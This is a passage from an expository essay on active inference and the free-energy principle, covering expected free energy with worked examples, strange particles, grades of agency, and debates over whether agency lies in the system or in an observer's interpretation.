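Here p₀ is a prior over policies, which can represent habits. F(π) is the variational free energy of past observations, assuming the system has been following π, and G(π) is the expected free energy of future ones. The softmax function, σ, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) presents this combination of past and future terms as the agent's posterior belief about policies.

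F(π) matters only if the system is unsure what it has been doing. Suppose a robot has no record of its motor signals and finds "go left" and "go right" equally attractive. It now sees a wall, which it would see with probability 0.9 after going left and 0.3 after going right. With exact inference, F(π) is the surprisal of the wall under each policy, which is 0.105 nats for left and 1.204 nats for right. The robot should therefore conclude, with odds of three to one, that it has been going left.

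Most recent simulations skip this step and give agents a record of their past actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared the two designs on two navigation tasks. The agents that had to infer their own actions performed about as well as the others, despite having less information. This suggests that a system can plan without a copy of its own motor signals, though it doesn't show whether animals do so.

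### The discrete model

For planning, researchers usually let time pass in steps and give the world a finite number of states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) is a standard synthesis of this approach. The generative model is

p(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T, π) = p(π) p(s₁) ∏ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, π) ∏ p(o_t | s_t)

where each product runs over time steps. Each state depends only on the state before it and the action taken, and each observation depends only on the present state. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process.

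Suppose an animal knows that one of two bushes, left or right, bears fruit. It can reach only the left one. Action A is to search the open ground, which yields food half the time whichever bush bears fruit. Action B is to search the left bush, which yields food only if the fruit is there.

| Part of the model | What it specifies | For the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | how probable each state is at the start | left or right, 0.5 each |
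| Likelihood | how probable each observation is in each state | food 0.5 on open ground; at the bush, 1 if the state is left and 0 if it is right |
| Transitions | how each action changes the state | the action moves the animal and leaves the fruit where it is |
| Preferences | how probable each observation is under the preferred distribution | food 0.8, no food 0.2 |
| Prior over policies | how probable each policy is before scoring | equal |

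The state therefore consists of the fruit's location and the animal's location, and an action changes only the animal's location.

In each cycle, the agent uses the latest observation to update its belief about the present state, which lowers variational free energy. For each policy, it predicts the states and observations that would follow and computes G. It converts these values of G into probabilities and either draws an action from them or takes the most probable one. The action changes the world, which produces a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

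Learning is usually slower. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), the agent counts how often it has inferred each combination of state and observation, and converts the counts into probabilities. For an animal that starts with a count of 1 for food and 1 for no food on open ground, the likelihood of finding food there is 0.5. Finding food once raises it to 2/3. With starting counts of 100 and 100, the same discovery would raise it only to 0.502.

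### Expected free energy

Unlike variational free energy, the score of a policy concerns observations that have not yet arrived, so it has to average over the ones that the model predicts:

G(π) = −E_q[ln p\*(o)] − E_q[D[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]]

The preferred distribution, p\*(o), gives a probability to each outcome. The first term is the expected cost, which is high when the policy tends to lead to outcomes with a low preferred probability. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far, on average, the observation will move the system's belief about the hidden state. A lower score is better, and expected information gain lowers a policy's score.

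The preferred distribution differs from the system's forecast. The animal's preferences give food a probability of 0.8, while its forecast gives food a probability of 0.5 under either action. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) object that much of the literature writes both distributions as P(o), which hides inconsistencies, and they use separate "target" and "forecast" distributions. This distinction does not settle whether a probability can play the part of a desire, or whether the free-energy principle entails this particular score.

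The same quantity can also be written as risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ p\*(o)] + E_q[H[p(o | s)]]

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes a policy would bring and the preferred outcomes. Ambiguity is the average entropy, H, of observations when the state is known, which measures how poorly states determine what the system will observe. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under the streetlight, where a glance will at least show whether the keys are there.

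To see that the two forms agree, start from Bayes' theorem. It gives

q(s | o, π) / q(s | π) = p(o | s) / q(o | π)

The logarithm of the left side, averaged over states and observations, is the information gain. The average logarithm of the right side is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Risk, for its part, is the expected cost minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Both forms of G therefore reduce to

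expected cost − entropy of predicted observations + ambiguity

Friston and colleagues list several older methods as special cases. A system with no preferences among outcomes would act only to gain information, as a statistician does when designing an experiment. A system whose observations revealed the state perfectly would face no ambiguity and would minimise only risk, which engineers call KL control. If a system is also unsure of the probabilities in its model, G has an extra term, novelty, for what the system would learn about them. The open ground has more novelty for an animal with counts of 1 and 1 than for one with counts of 100 and 100.

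Some papers, including the one by Nuijten and colleagues, measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, so the value of "expected free energy" can differ between papers. Champion and colleagues show that risk over states is never lower than risk over observations, provided that the preferred and forecast distributions share the same likelihood. Under that condition, an agent can have any preferences over states but only some preferences over observations. Suppose there are two states, and food appears with probability 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. No mixture of the two can make food 80 per cent probable, because that would require state probabilities of 2 and −1.

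### A choice between two actions

Both of the animal's actions yield food with probability 0.5, so they have the same expected log preference, 0.5 × ln 0.8 + 0.5 × ln 0.2 = −0.916 nats. The animal learns nothing about which bush bears fruit by searching open ground, whether or not it finds food there. Searching the left bush raises its belief in the true state from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

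| | Action A: open ground | Action B: left bush |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.693 | 0 |
| Expected free energy, G | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Probability of choosing it | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Cost minus information gain gives the same totals as risk plus ambiguity. The softmax weights are e^(−0.223) = 0.8 and e^(−0.916) = 0.4, so the animal searches the bush with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3.

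What the animal finds in the bush changes its next choice. If the bush has fruit, searching it again will teach the animal nothing more, but food is now certain, so the expected cost falls from 0.916 to 0.223. This fall offsets the lost information, so the score is unchanged and the probability of returning is still 2/3. If the bush is empty, the cost of searching it again rises to −ln 0.2 = 1.609, and the probability of returning drops to 1/3.

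Da Costa and colleagues point out that without the information gain, minimising G would amount to maximising expected utility, with ln p\*(o) as the utility of an outcome. An animal that maximised this utility and had only one choice to make would be indifferent between A and B. With two choices it would start with the bush, because knowing where the fruit is raises its chance of food on the second search from 0.5 to 0.75. That improvement adds 0.347 nats of utility, whereas expected free energy counts all 0.693 nats for the bush at once, even if the animal will never choose again. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise its total expected reward, often handles exploration by adding a separate bonus for it. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) see another difference in where the goals come from, because in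 reinforcement learning each environment has to supply its own reward signal, while an active inference agent keeps its preferences from one environment to the next. Some of these differences come only from how the problem is formulated. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* notes that rewards can be treated as a kind of observation, and Da Costa and colleagues argue that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable predictions and preferences.

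### From the choice to the muscles

An agent that picks the better action only two times in three may seem too indecisive, so many models multiply G by a precision that represents confidence in policies. A precision of 4 raises the odds in favour of the bush from 2:1 to 16:1. Limanowski and colleagues connect this precision with dopamine, which would give the theory a second way to explain why patients with Parkinson's disease have trouble starting to move.

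A discrete policy such as "search the left bush" doesn't specify muscle lengths, so it can't move a limb by itself. Limanowski and colleagues describe a simulation that joins planning to movement in three levels. The highest level tracks which of three targets is lit, the middle level uses expected free energy to select a series of hand positions, and the lowest turns these into smooth trajectories and proprioceptive predictions, which simulated reflexes carry out. When the researchers lowered the precision of policies, the arm stayed in the middle and reached none of the targets. When they raised the precision of the sensory signals instead, the arm moved almost normally but had exaggerated tendon reflexes, like those of some patients after a stroke. Different faults in the model can therefore produce behavior that resembles different disorders, but showing that the disorders have those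 causes requires measurements of patients.

### How researchers now build such agents

The number of policies is the main practical obstacle. With four possible actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are more than a million action sequences to score. Earlier programs searched these sequences with special procedures and used variational inference only for perception and learning.

Nuijten and colleagues use the same procedure for planning by adding two kinds of prior to the generative model. Preference priors make desired states probable. Epistemic priors make a plan more probable if it keeps many states open or leads to states and observations from which the agent can learn. Minimising variational free energy over the enlarged model then minimises the average G plus a complexity term, which penalises plans that rely on departures from the model's predictions. The agent's curiosity still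 comes from priors that the designers chose to produce it, so the result does not show that every system that minimises free energy must be curious.

The procedure can also produce a rule that selects each action based on the current state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. In a maze where actions had random effects, this rule did better than fixed plans. The method also worked in a grid world where the agent can see only part of its surroundings and has to use a key to open a door, a problem too large for earlier programs that store every probability in a table. A related paper, *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2025), found that agents with epistemic priors did consistently better on two tasks involving uncertainty than KL-control agents, which minimise risk and ignore ambiguity. Both papers use message passing,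 in which each part of the model updates its beliefs from summaries computed by neighbouring parts, so no central program has to list the possible futures.

Other designs separate learning from planning. The agent in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) explores for several episodes and fits its model to the data by minimising variational free energy. It then improves its policy by minimising expected free energy over trajectories simulated with the model, before exploring again. *AXIOM* (2025) applies active inference to simple video games, working from screen pixels. One part of its model divides the image into objects and adds new ones as they appear, another identifies types of motion such as falling and bouncing, and a third learns how objects affect one another and how these interactions relate to the agent's actions and rewards. The model updates after every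 frame, and its accompanying benchmark allows 10,000 interactions to learn each game.

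## The view that an agent models the consequences of its own actions

Some proponents of the free-energy principle think that a system is an agent only if its generative model includes the consequences of its own actions. For example, an animal that chooses between searching open ground and searching a bush has to predict what each search would bring. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl makes no such predictions, although its movement can be described as a descent towards lower surprisal. These proponents therefore think that persistence is not enough for agency.

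### The privacy of the future

While the animal is still choosing, the fruit it might find in the bush has not affected its senses. The discovery exists only as a variable in the animal's model, with a probability of 0.5. If the animal searches the open ground instead, the discovery never happens, but predicting it still influenced the choice.

An observer sees only the animal's blanket, meaning what reaches its senses and what it does. In the path paper, Friston and colleagues call the internal states "private" to the particle. They also cite the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that any pair of behaviour and preferences is optimal under some prior beliefs. An observer can therefore always find a model under which the animal chose well, but the theorem is no evidence that the animal uses that model.

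Suppose an animal can either search a bush for fruit or take one other action, and it searches the bush two times in three. It may be planning, which here means scoring both actions by expected free energy, or it may predict nothing and have a fixed habit of searching the bush with probability 2/3. An observer can test this by letting the animal see that the bush is empty. The probability of searching it then drops to 1/3 if the animal is planning and stays at 2/3 if it has the fixed habit. A longer list of habits, with a separate entry for empty bushes, would match the planner's behavior again. But the list has to grow as tests are added, whereas one small model of bushes and fruit covers them all, so the evidence for planning can become strong but never conclusive.

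Researchers can also look inside an animal with brain imaging and electrode recordings, which Friston and colleagues describe as ways of peering through the blanket. But a recording doesn't show which signals are predictions, so researchers still need a hypothesis about the animal's model to interpret it.

### Strange particles

The path paper turns the narrower view of agency into a condition on how the parts of a system influence one another. In an ordinary particle, both the sensory states, s, and the active states, a, can directly influence the internal states, μ. (Here s no longer stands for hidden causes.) Definition 4 defines a strange particle as a conservative particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states, so the flow of the internal states changes from f_μ(s, a, μ) to f_μ(s, μ). The particle's actions can then affect its internal states only through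 the sensations that result. Friston and colleagues took the name from Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loop", a series of steps that leads back to its starting point, because beliefs lead to actions, which change sensations, which change beliefs.

When an image shifts across the retina, such an interior has to work out whether the eye turned or the scene moved. Only one of these can have happened, because the two shifts would otherwise cancel. Suppose the eye turns with prior probability 0.5 and the scene moves with probability 0.1, independently of the eye. The probability that only the eye moved is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that only the scene moved is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After the shift, the system should therefore assign probability 0.9 to its eye having turned. If the interior received a direct signal that the eye had turned, it could conclude that the scene had stayed still.

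A strange particle's beliefs thus cover its own actions as well as the outside world. The quantity that scores them is the generalised free energy, a name that Parr and Friston had already used in *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019):

F_gen(s, μ) = D[q_μ(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s)] − ln p(s, μ)

Like variational free energy, this quantity is the gap between a belief and the exact posterior, plus a surprisal. But action, which was previously part of the evidence, is now one of the things the particle has beliefs about. The proof that the most likely internal path minimises it works the same way as before, and the pairing of paths with beliefs is still a conjecture.

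The prior probability of an action, which was 0.5 for turning the eye, depends on expected free energy. In the path paper, an action has a higher prior probability when its expected free energy is lower. The interior therefore predicts that the particle will act as a good planner would. The active states then fulfil the prediction, much as reflexes raise an arm.

Under the strict definition, the particle has less to infer than the eye example suggests. The whole sensory path of a conservative particle determines its actions, so the exact posterior leaves no uncertainty about what it has done. The remaining uncertainty is about the outside world and future sensations. Friston and colleagues treat those sensations as random variables, which is how their account includes planning.

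They also point out that someone watching a fish would say it searches for food, but if the fish is a strange particle, it believes that the water luckily carries it along in a way that brings food to its mouth. It has beliefs about its movements but does not believe that it produces them.

The paper illustrates strange particles with two simulations, which differ in how far the agent looks ahead. In one, an arm writes letters. Its prior beliefs specify a sequence of locations that attract the fingertip, and the joints move to fulfil the resulting predictions. The same internal state responds to a downward stroke when the agent writes and when it only watches the writing, somewhat like the "mirror neurons" recorded in monkeys. In the other simulation, an eye explores a picture to find out whether the face in it is upright, inverted or rotated. Unlike the arm, which follows a script, this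 agent compares possible actions before each movement by calculating how much it would learn from looking at each location. Locations it has just examined lose their value.

### Reactive, "sentient" and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston et al., *Neural Computation*, 2025) starts from the comparison of possible actions. It distinguishes three grades of behaviour by how the system selects an action.

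| Behaviour | How the system selects an action | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It fulfils a present prediction or looks up a response to the present state | Thermostats |
| "Sentient" | It predicts the sensations that would follow from each action and scores them by expected free energy | Insects, perhaps |
| Intentional | It also works backwards from an intended state and avoids actions that would prevent it from getting there | Mammals, perhaps |

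"Sentient" here refers only to planning from predicted sensations, not to the ability to feel, which is its usual meaning. Friston and colleagues leave open whether subjective experience could be defined similarly. Their usage has changed since the path paper, which treats any behaviour based on inference as sentient and grants a thermostat a weak form of sentience. The later paper classes thermostats as merely reactive. Scientists had objected to the word when an earlier team applied it to cultured neurons that learned to play the video game Pong.

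The claims about animals are illustrations and are not based on experiments with them. Friston and colleagues write only that insects "might" be sentient and that mammals "might" be intentional. They add that a baby could not act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of its world. Human babies are mammals, so an individual's grade must depend on what it has learned as well as on its species.

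The boundary between reactive and "sentient" behaviour is less clear than it appears in the table. Friston and colleagues class Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, as reactive. A Q-learning program stores a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value. The stored values reflect long-term reward, but the program doesn't predict what will happen next, so it fits the definition of reactive behaviour well. However, Friston and colleagues also class KL control as reactive, even though it compares anticipated states with preferred ones. Their claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain either of the higher grades also seems too strong. As they acknowledge, model-based reinforcement learning simulates possible futures before choosing an action, which should count as planning from consequences by their own definition.

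### Planning backwards from a goal

Intentional behaviour requires an intended state as its goal, meaning a hidden state of the world that the system believes it will reach, such as being in a certain room. The preferences in expected free energy instead concern observations, such as finding food. Friston and colleagues call the method for reaching an intended state inductive planning, after the backwards induction that engineers use in dynamic programming.

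Suppose an animal in room 1 intends to reach room 5. Room 1 has doors to rooms 2 and 3. Room 2 is a dead end, room 3 leads to room 4, and room 4 leads to room 5. The animal can also stay where it is. Starting from the goal, the method lists every room from which the animal could arrive within a given number of moves:

| Moves allowed | Rooms from which it can reach room 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4, 5 |
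| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Room 1 first appears in the list at three moves, so the next move must take the animal to one of the rooms in the two-move list. The only one it can enter directly is room 3. The method gives room 2 a high cost and repeats the procedure after each move. In the general case, the probability of an action is

P(action) = σ(−G − H)

where G is expected free energy and H is the expected cost of entering a state that the backward search has excluded. Among the actions that remain, the system still prefers those that are informative or lead to good outcomes.

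The backward search is fast because it checks only whether a move is possible, which takes simple yes-or-no operations. Friston and colleagues tested it on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four balls, three pegs and 360 possible arrangements. They gave two simulated agents the same 100 problems, and both agents looked only one move ahead when they scored actions. The agent that only preferred outcomes resembling the target solved no problem that needed more than four moves, because long solutions often require moves that temporarily make the arrangement look less like the target. The agent that planned backwards solved all 100, including problems that needed eight moves or more.

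The method also accounted for preferences about the route through a maze. The agent first explored for 256 steps, learning where the unpleasant black squares were. Its designers then gave it a target. It took a short cut across a black square when its preference for white squares was mild, but took a path of about 20 steps that avoided every black square when the preference was strong.

These results show that a backward search can make a short-sighted planner much more capable, but the designers specified the target in every case, so the results don't explain where intentions come from. Friston and colleagues compare this to telling a child what is expected of her, and suggest that agents could learn intended states from experience. The method also requires precise knowledge of possible moves. This limits the method, and it seems an odd condition for having intentions at all, because people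 often intend to reach places before they know whether a route exists.

### Anticipating is different from considering alternatives

*From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) drew a similar boundary earlier, in its account of when cognition began. It describes three imaginary creatures based loosely on the bacterium *E. coli*. All three swim in search of nutrients and differ only in their generative models.

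The simplest creature expects nutrient molecules to occupy its receptors, and an empty receptor produces a prediction error. If the total error has fallen since the last sample, the creature keeps swimming in the same direction. If the error has risen, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It has no record of where it has been, and a slight dip in the nutrient signal can make it abandon a rich stream of food.

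The second creature has an internal clock and a hierarchical model, in which higher levels track slower changes. Its surroundings become colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. It learns to associate this extra effort with a phase of its clock, and slows its metabolism before the temperature drops. One cold morning doesn't disrupt the routine. But if someone moved the creature from a European winter to an Australian summer, it would adjust only slowly, because it cannot work out what would happen if it behaved differently.

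If sunlight might dry up its food, the third creature can compare what tumbling would lead to in a bright environment and in a shady one, and judge which environment is more like its own. It can also act to find out which one it is in. Corcoran and colleagues call this counterfactual inference and propose that cognition begins with it.

The creature with the clock is an important case for any theory that ties agency to the future, because it prepares for the night before night comes but never compares the results of different actions. By the definitions in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, its behaviour would still be reactive. The narrower view therefore requires a model containing several futures that depend on what the system does, not just a model that extends into the future.

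Corcoran and colleagues call all three creatures agents and say that each gathers evidence for its own model. Hohwy can therefore combine the two views by saying that everything alive is self-evidencing but only some living things are cognitive. Real *E. coli* are far more complicated than the simplest of the three creatures, and they would count as cognitive if experiments showed that they seek information to plan later movements. If a simpler mechanism explained the same behaviour, Corcoran and colleagues would not call them cognitive.

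The main alternative is that cognition fades gradually into simpler forms of regulation, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested. Corcoran and colleagues object that terms such as "proto-cognition" don't explain what the simpler organisms lack. They accept that the gradual view would be better if adding levels to a hierarchical model were enough to produce sophisticated cognition.

### Thick models of time

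Counterfactual models differ in how far into the future they reach. In *'Seeing the Dark'*, Limanowski and Friston (2018) call a model temporally "thick" when its policies extend far ahead. They distinguish thickness from the depth of a hierarchy. For instance, a bird may recognise a song by tracking notes at one level and phrases at another, without considering what it would hear if it attended to a different bird.

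The number of possible histories grows quickly with thickness. If a system has two actions at each step and each can lead to two observations, there are 4 possible histories after one step and 1,024 after five. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that the system must then select one course of action because it can do only one thing at a time. He thinks this implies choice, and even free will in what he admits is a superficial sense.

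Both papers also connect thickness with consciousness, which goes well beyond the claim about agency. *Designs on consciousness*, an essay on literature and predictive processing, quotes Friston's proposal that mind arises when self-evidencing acquires "a temporal thickness or counterfactual depth". A longer horizon explains why a system can pursue distant goals, but the equations don't explain why doing so should feel like anything.

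### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

The fish that thinks the water carries it to its food seems to lack something that human agents have. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) explains that a strange particle has beliefs about the outside world and about its actions, but none about its own internal states. It therefore cannot represent how those states relate to its actions, so it cannot recognise itself as the source of what it does.

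Their solution is a particle inside a particle, with a second blanket in the interior that separates a higher level of internal states from a lower one. The lower level encodes beliefs about the world, and the higher level encodes beliefs about the lower level. The higher level can also act on the lower one, for example by changing the precision of its beliefs, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare to directing attention.

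They define the sense of agency as a joint belief about the lower internal states, μ₁, and the actions, a. Its strength is

D[q(μ₁, a) ‖ q(μ₁) q(a)]

This is the mutual information between internal states and actions according to the system's own beliefs. Suppose the lower level can be in a "left" or a "right" state and the body can move left or right, with each state and each movement occurring half the time. If the higher level believes state and movement always match, the strength is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The strength falls to 0.193 nats if it believes they match 80 per cent of the time, and to zero if it believes they are unrelated.

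One weakness of this measure is that mutual information has no direction. A passenger who knows a bus route by heart may think "left" just before every left turn. If the passenger believes the thoughts and turns always match, the measure takes its maximum value, even though the passenger knows that the driver is steering. A sense of agency seems to require a belief that one's internal states cause the movement.

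Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with people's behaviour in a task where participants try to work out which of several moving squares on a screen they control. This would be a useful test because participants have to distinguish control from coincidence. The exact conditions under which a physical system has such nested beliefs are still an open problem. The number of levels must be finite, since each one adds complexity that better predictions have to justify. The innermost states therefore form a "cognitive core", about which the system has no beliefs.

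### Whether the two definitions agree

Definition 4 of the path paper restricts how a system's states are connected, requiring that active states not directly influence internal states. The distinction between reactive and "sentient" behaviour depends instead on whether the system's model predicts what different actions would lead to, and a system can meet either condition without the other.

| System | Are its actions hidden from its interior? | Does it compare the consequences of different actions? |
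|---|---|---|
| Simulated eye exploring a face | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated arm writing letters | Yes | No |
| Planning program with direct access to its past actions | No | Yes |
| Lookup table with direct access to its past actions | No | No |

The planning program corresponds to the "action-aware" agents in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*. It scores policies by their consequences but fails Definition 4. A defender could answer that the record of past actions is part of the program's internal states, which store what it decided. The wiring would then satisfy the definition, but the program would not need to infer its actions, which the definition was meant to require. The result also depends on where one draws the line between internal and active states.

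A defender could cite a lemma in the path paper to argue that the simulated arm behaves as if it had compared its options. The lemma shows that the most likely actions of any conservative particle have the lowest expected free energy. But it describes the path the particle takes, whereas a planner also represents paths it doesn't take. The narrower view of agency needs the content condition, which captures this difference.

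The condition that an agent models the consequences of its actions need not depend on expected free energy, either. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* shows that standard approximation methods can infer an agent's future sensations without it. A system that used those methods to predict the results of its actions would still meet the condition.

The two conditions could also lead to different verdicts on a real organism. A strange particle has to be conservative, with negligible random fluctuations, but a swimming bacterium is so small that collisions with water molecules constantly knock it off course. Definition 4 would probably exclude it for that reason alone, even if experiments showed that it planned its route.

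## The view that agency is an interpretation a system supports

An observer can always find some model that fits a system's behaviour, so some researchers have stopped looking for a single true model. They hold that observers attribute beliefs and goals to a system, and they ask which attributions its dynamics permit.

### Whose model is it?

Friston often writes that things "look as if" they infer. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, go further and call inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object may or may not entertain. In their view, a cell need not calculate a posterior to move like something that does, just as a ball need not calculate its path to follow it.

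Much of the earlier literature treats the brain as encoding the generative model in the strengths of its connections. Friston and colleagues now regard that model as the scientist's description of how all the variables depend on one another, and the internal states as encoding only a belief about the outside. They write that claiming the brain contains the generative model would confuse a map with its territory. If an agent is a system whose model covers the consequences of its actions, and the model is part of a scientist's description, then being an agent depends partly on the description. Friston and colleagues add, however, that the model describes a causal structure the system really has and exploits.

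Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, defends instrumentalism, the view that free-energy models are tools that scientists use and organisms do not. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, separates a model's structure, which is its equations, from its construal, which is what someone takes the equations to describe. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed equations in 1910 for chemical reactions that catalyse themselves, and in 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic flourished when the First World War halted most fishing. It would be odd to ask whether the equations are true before knowing whether they concern chemicals or fish. Andrews thinks people make this mistake when they ask whether the free-energy principle is true, because the principle is only a structure. If so, we cannot use the principle to decide whether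 a bacterium is an agent until someone adds a construal.

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, arguing that free-energy models can aim to describe what systems are really like. They accuse instrumentalists of a "literalist fallacy", which is to conclude that a model is merely a tool because it is not literally true. Physicists learn about real slopes from frictionless planes, and about real engines from Carnot's ideal one. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff similarly argue that a Markov blanket can represent a cell's real boundary even if the cell does not literally have a blanket. Pisano replies for the instrumentalists in *An instrumentalist take on the models of the Free-Energy Principle*, arguing that these models are plausibly meant to match their targets part for part and are very unlikely to do so.

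Friston and Kirchhoff disagree about how much idealisation is involved. Friston compares the brain to the moon. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and Friston thinks inference describes neural activity just as exactly at a suitable scale. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff replies that the description of the moon is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He likens the principle to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a U-shaped hollow climbs to its starting height on the other side. That law holds only without friction or air resistance.

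The charge of literalism seems fair, but it shows only that realism is compatible with idealisation. A real slope approximates a frictionless plane because its friction is small, but we still need to know what it would mean for a cell to approximate inference. Kirchhoff and colleagues quote an answer from Hohwy, who thinks a system literally performs approximate inference if its states are close to those it would have if it were computing exact inference. To apply this test, we need to know which belief corresponds to which state.

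### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws governing the system's parts, and the design stance relies on what it was built to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Nobody needs the stance for a stone, since physics is enough to predict that it will stay put. Dennett also held that the patterns that make the stance work are real, although taking it is optional.

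### When a state can count as a belief

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, keep the optional stance but replace Dennett's test of prediction with a test of consistency. They start with a machine, meaning anything whose internal state changes, perhaps randomly, in response to inputs. An interpretation map, ψ, assigns to each state y a probability distribution over a hidden variable θ. The observer also supplies a model, p(o | θ), of how the hidden variable produces the input o. In the simplest case θ never changes, and the interpretation is consistent if

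ψ(θ | y) p(o | θ) = p(o | y) ψ(θ | y′)

whenever the input o can take the machine from state y to state y′. Here p(o | y) is the average of p(o | θ) under the belief assigned to y. This is Bayes' theorem, with ψ(θ | y) as the prior and ψ(θ | y′) as the posterior. It requires that two routes lead to the same belief. One can translate the machine's state into a belief and update that belief, or let the machine change and translate its new state.

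A device counts coin tosses and has recorded h heads and t tails so far. A common way to represent a belief about θ, the coin's probability of landing heads, is the Beta distribution Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). By Bayes' theorem, seeing heads adds 1 to a and seeing tails adds 1 to b. The device adds 1 to h or t on the same occasions, so an observer can consistently read its state (h, t) as the belief Beta(h+1, t+1) or as the belief Beta(h+2, t+2).

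| State (h, t) | Mean of Beta(h+1, t+1) | Mean of Beta(h+2, t+2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 1) | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| (4, 1) | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| (300, 100) | 0.749 | 0.748 |

Reading the counter as Beta(h+1, t+1) gives it a prior on which every possible bias is equally probable, while Beta(h+2, t+2) gives it a prior that mildly favors a fair coin. Both readings update correctly after every toss, so the dynamics do not fix the prior. More tosses bring these two readings closer together, but they do not remove the ambiguity, because Beta(h+1000, t+1000) is also consistent and still has a mean of only 0.542 after 300 heads and 100 tails.

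Interpretations can differ in their hypotheses as well as their priors. Virgo and colleagues show that a counter like this also supports an interpretation with only two possible coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.75 and one that lands heads with probability 0.25. Each head then triples the odds in favour of the first coin, and each tail divides them by three. At (3, 1) the odds are nine to one, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

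But the dynamics do exclude some readings. Suppose a simpler device stores only the difference, h − t. It supports the two-coin reading, since the odds depend only on the difference. It cannot support either Beta reading, because a head followed by a tail returns it to its earlier state, whereas a Beta distribution would then put more probability on the coin being roughly fair. Anyone can establish this by measuring how the device changes.

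The definition does not mention the machine's surroundings, so a machine can have consistent beliefs that are false. If someone feeds the original counter strictly alternating heads and tails, it will update correctly by its own model and grow more and more confident that it is watching a fair coin. The definition also does not constrain the machine's next state after an input that the attributed belief rules out. If an observer interprets a machine as certain that a coin has two heads, the machine may do anything after a tail and the interpretation will still be consistent.

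Noise causes a more serious difficulty. Virgo and colleagues show that consistency depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. If a finite machine has any chance of jumping from each state to every other on every input, its only consistent interpretations are trivial, assigning the same belief to every state. A real cell is subject to thermal noise, so the exact definition may allow only trivial interpretations of it. They expect that a similar condition exists for approximate inference, but do not supply one.

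### Adding goals

A machine that only updates beliefs is a reasoner and not yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the definition to machines that also produce outputs. The observer now attributes a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem that planning agents in active inference face, with a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The reading has to meet two conditions. The beliefs must update as Bayes' theorem requires, given the actions, and every output must be the best action for the belief that goes with the current state:

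ω(y) = π\*(ψ(y))

where ω(y) is the machine's output in state y and π\* is the optimal policy for the problem. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with a reading of this kind.

Suppose the coin counter also displays "heads" when h is greater than t and "tails" otherwise. An observer who adopts Beta(h+1, t+1) can say that the device's goal is to guess the next toss, while one who adopts the two-coin reading can say that its goal is to name the coin in use. The display is optimal for both goals. The device never receives a reward that could show which goal it has, because the rewards are part of the observer's reading.

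To prove that machines of this kind exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of one of two hidden conditions, and the machine changes its action when the number crosses 0.1188. The definition requires perfect reasoning and optimal action, so it excludes anyone who reasons badly from their evidence. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these requirements for precision and do not consider them realistic for living organisms.

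### Judging from behaviour alone

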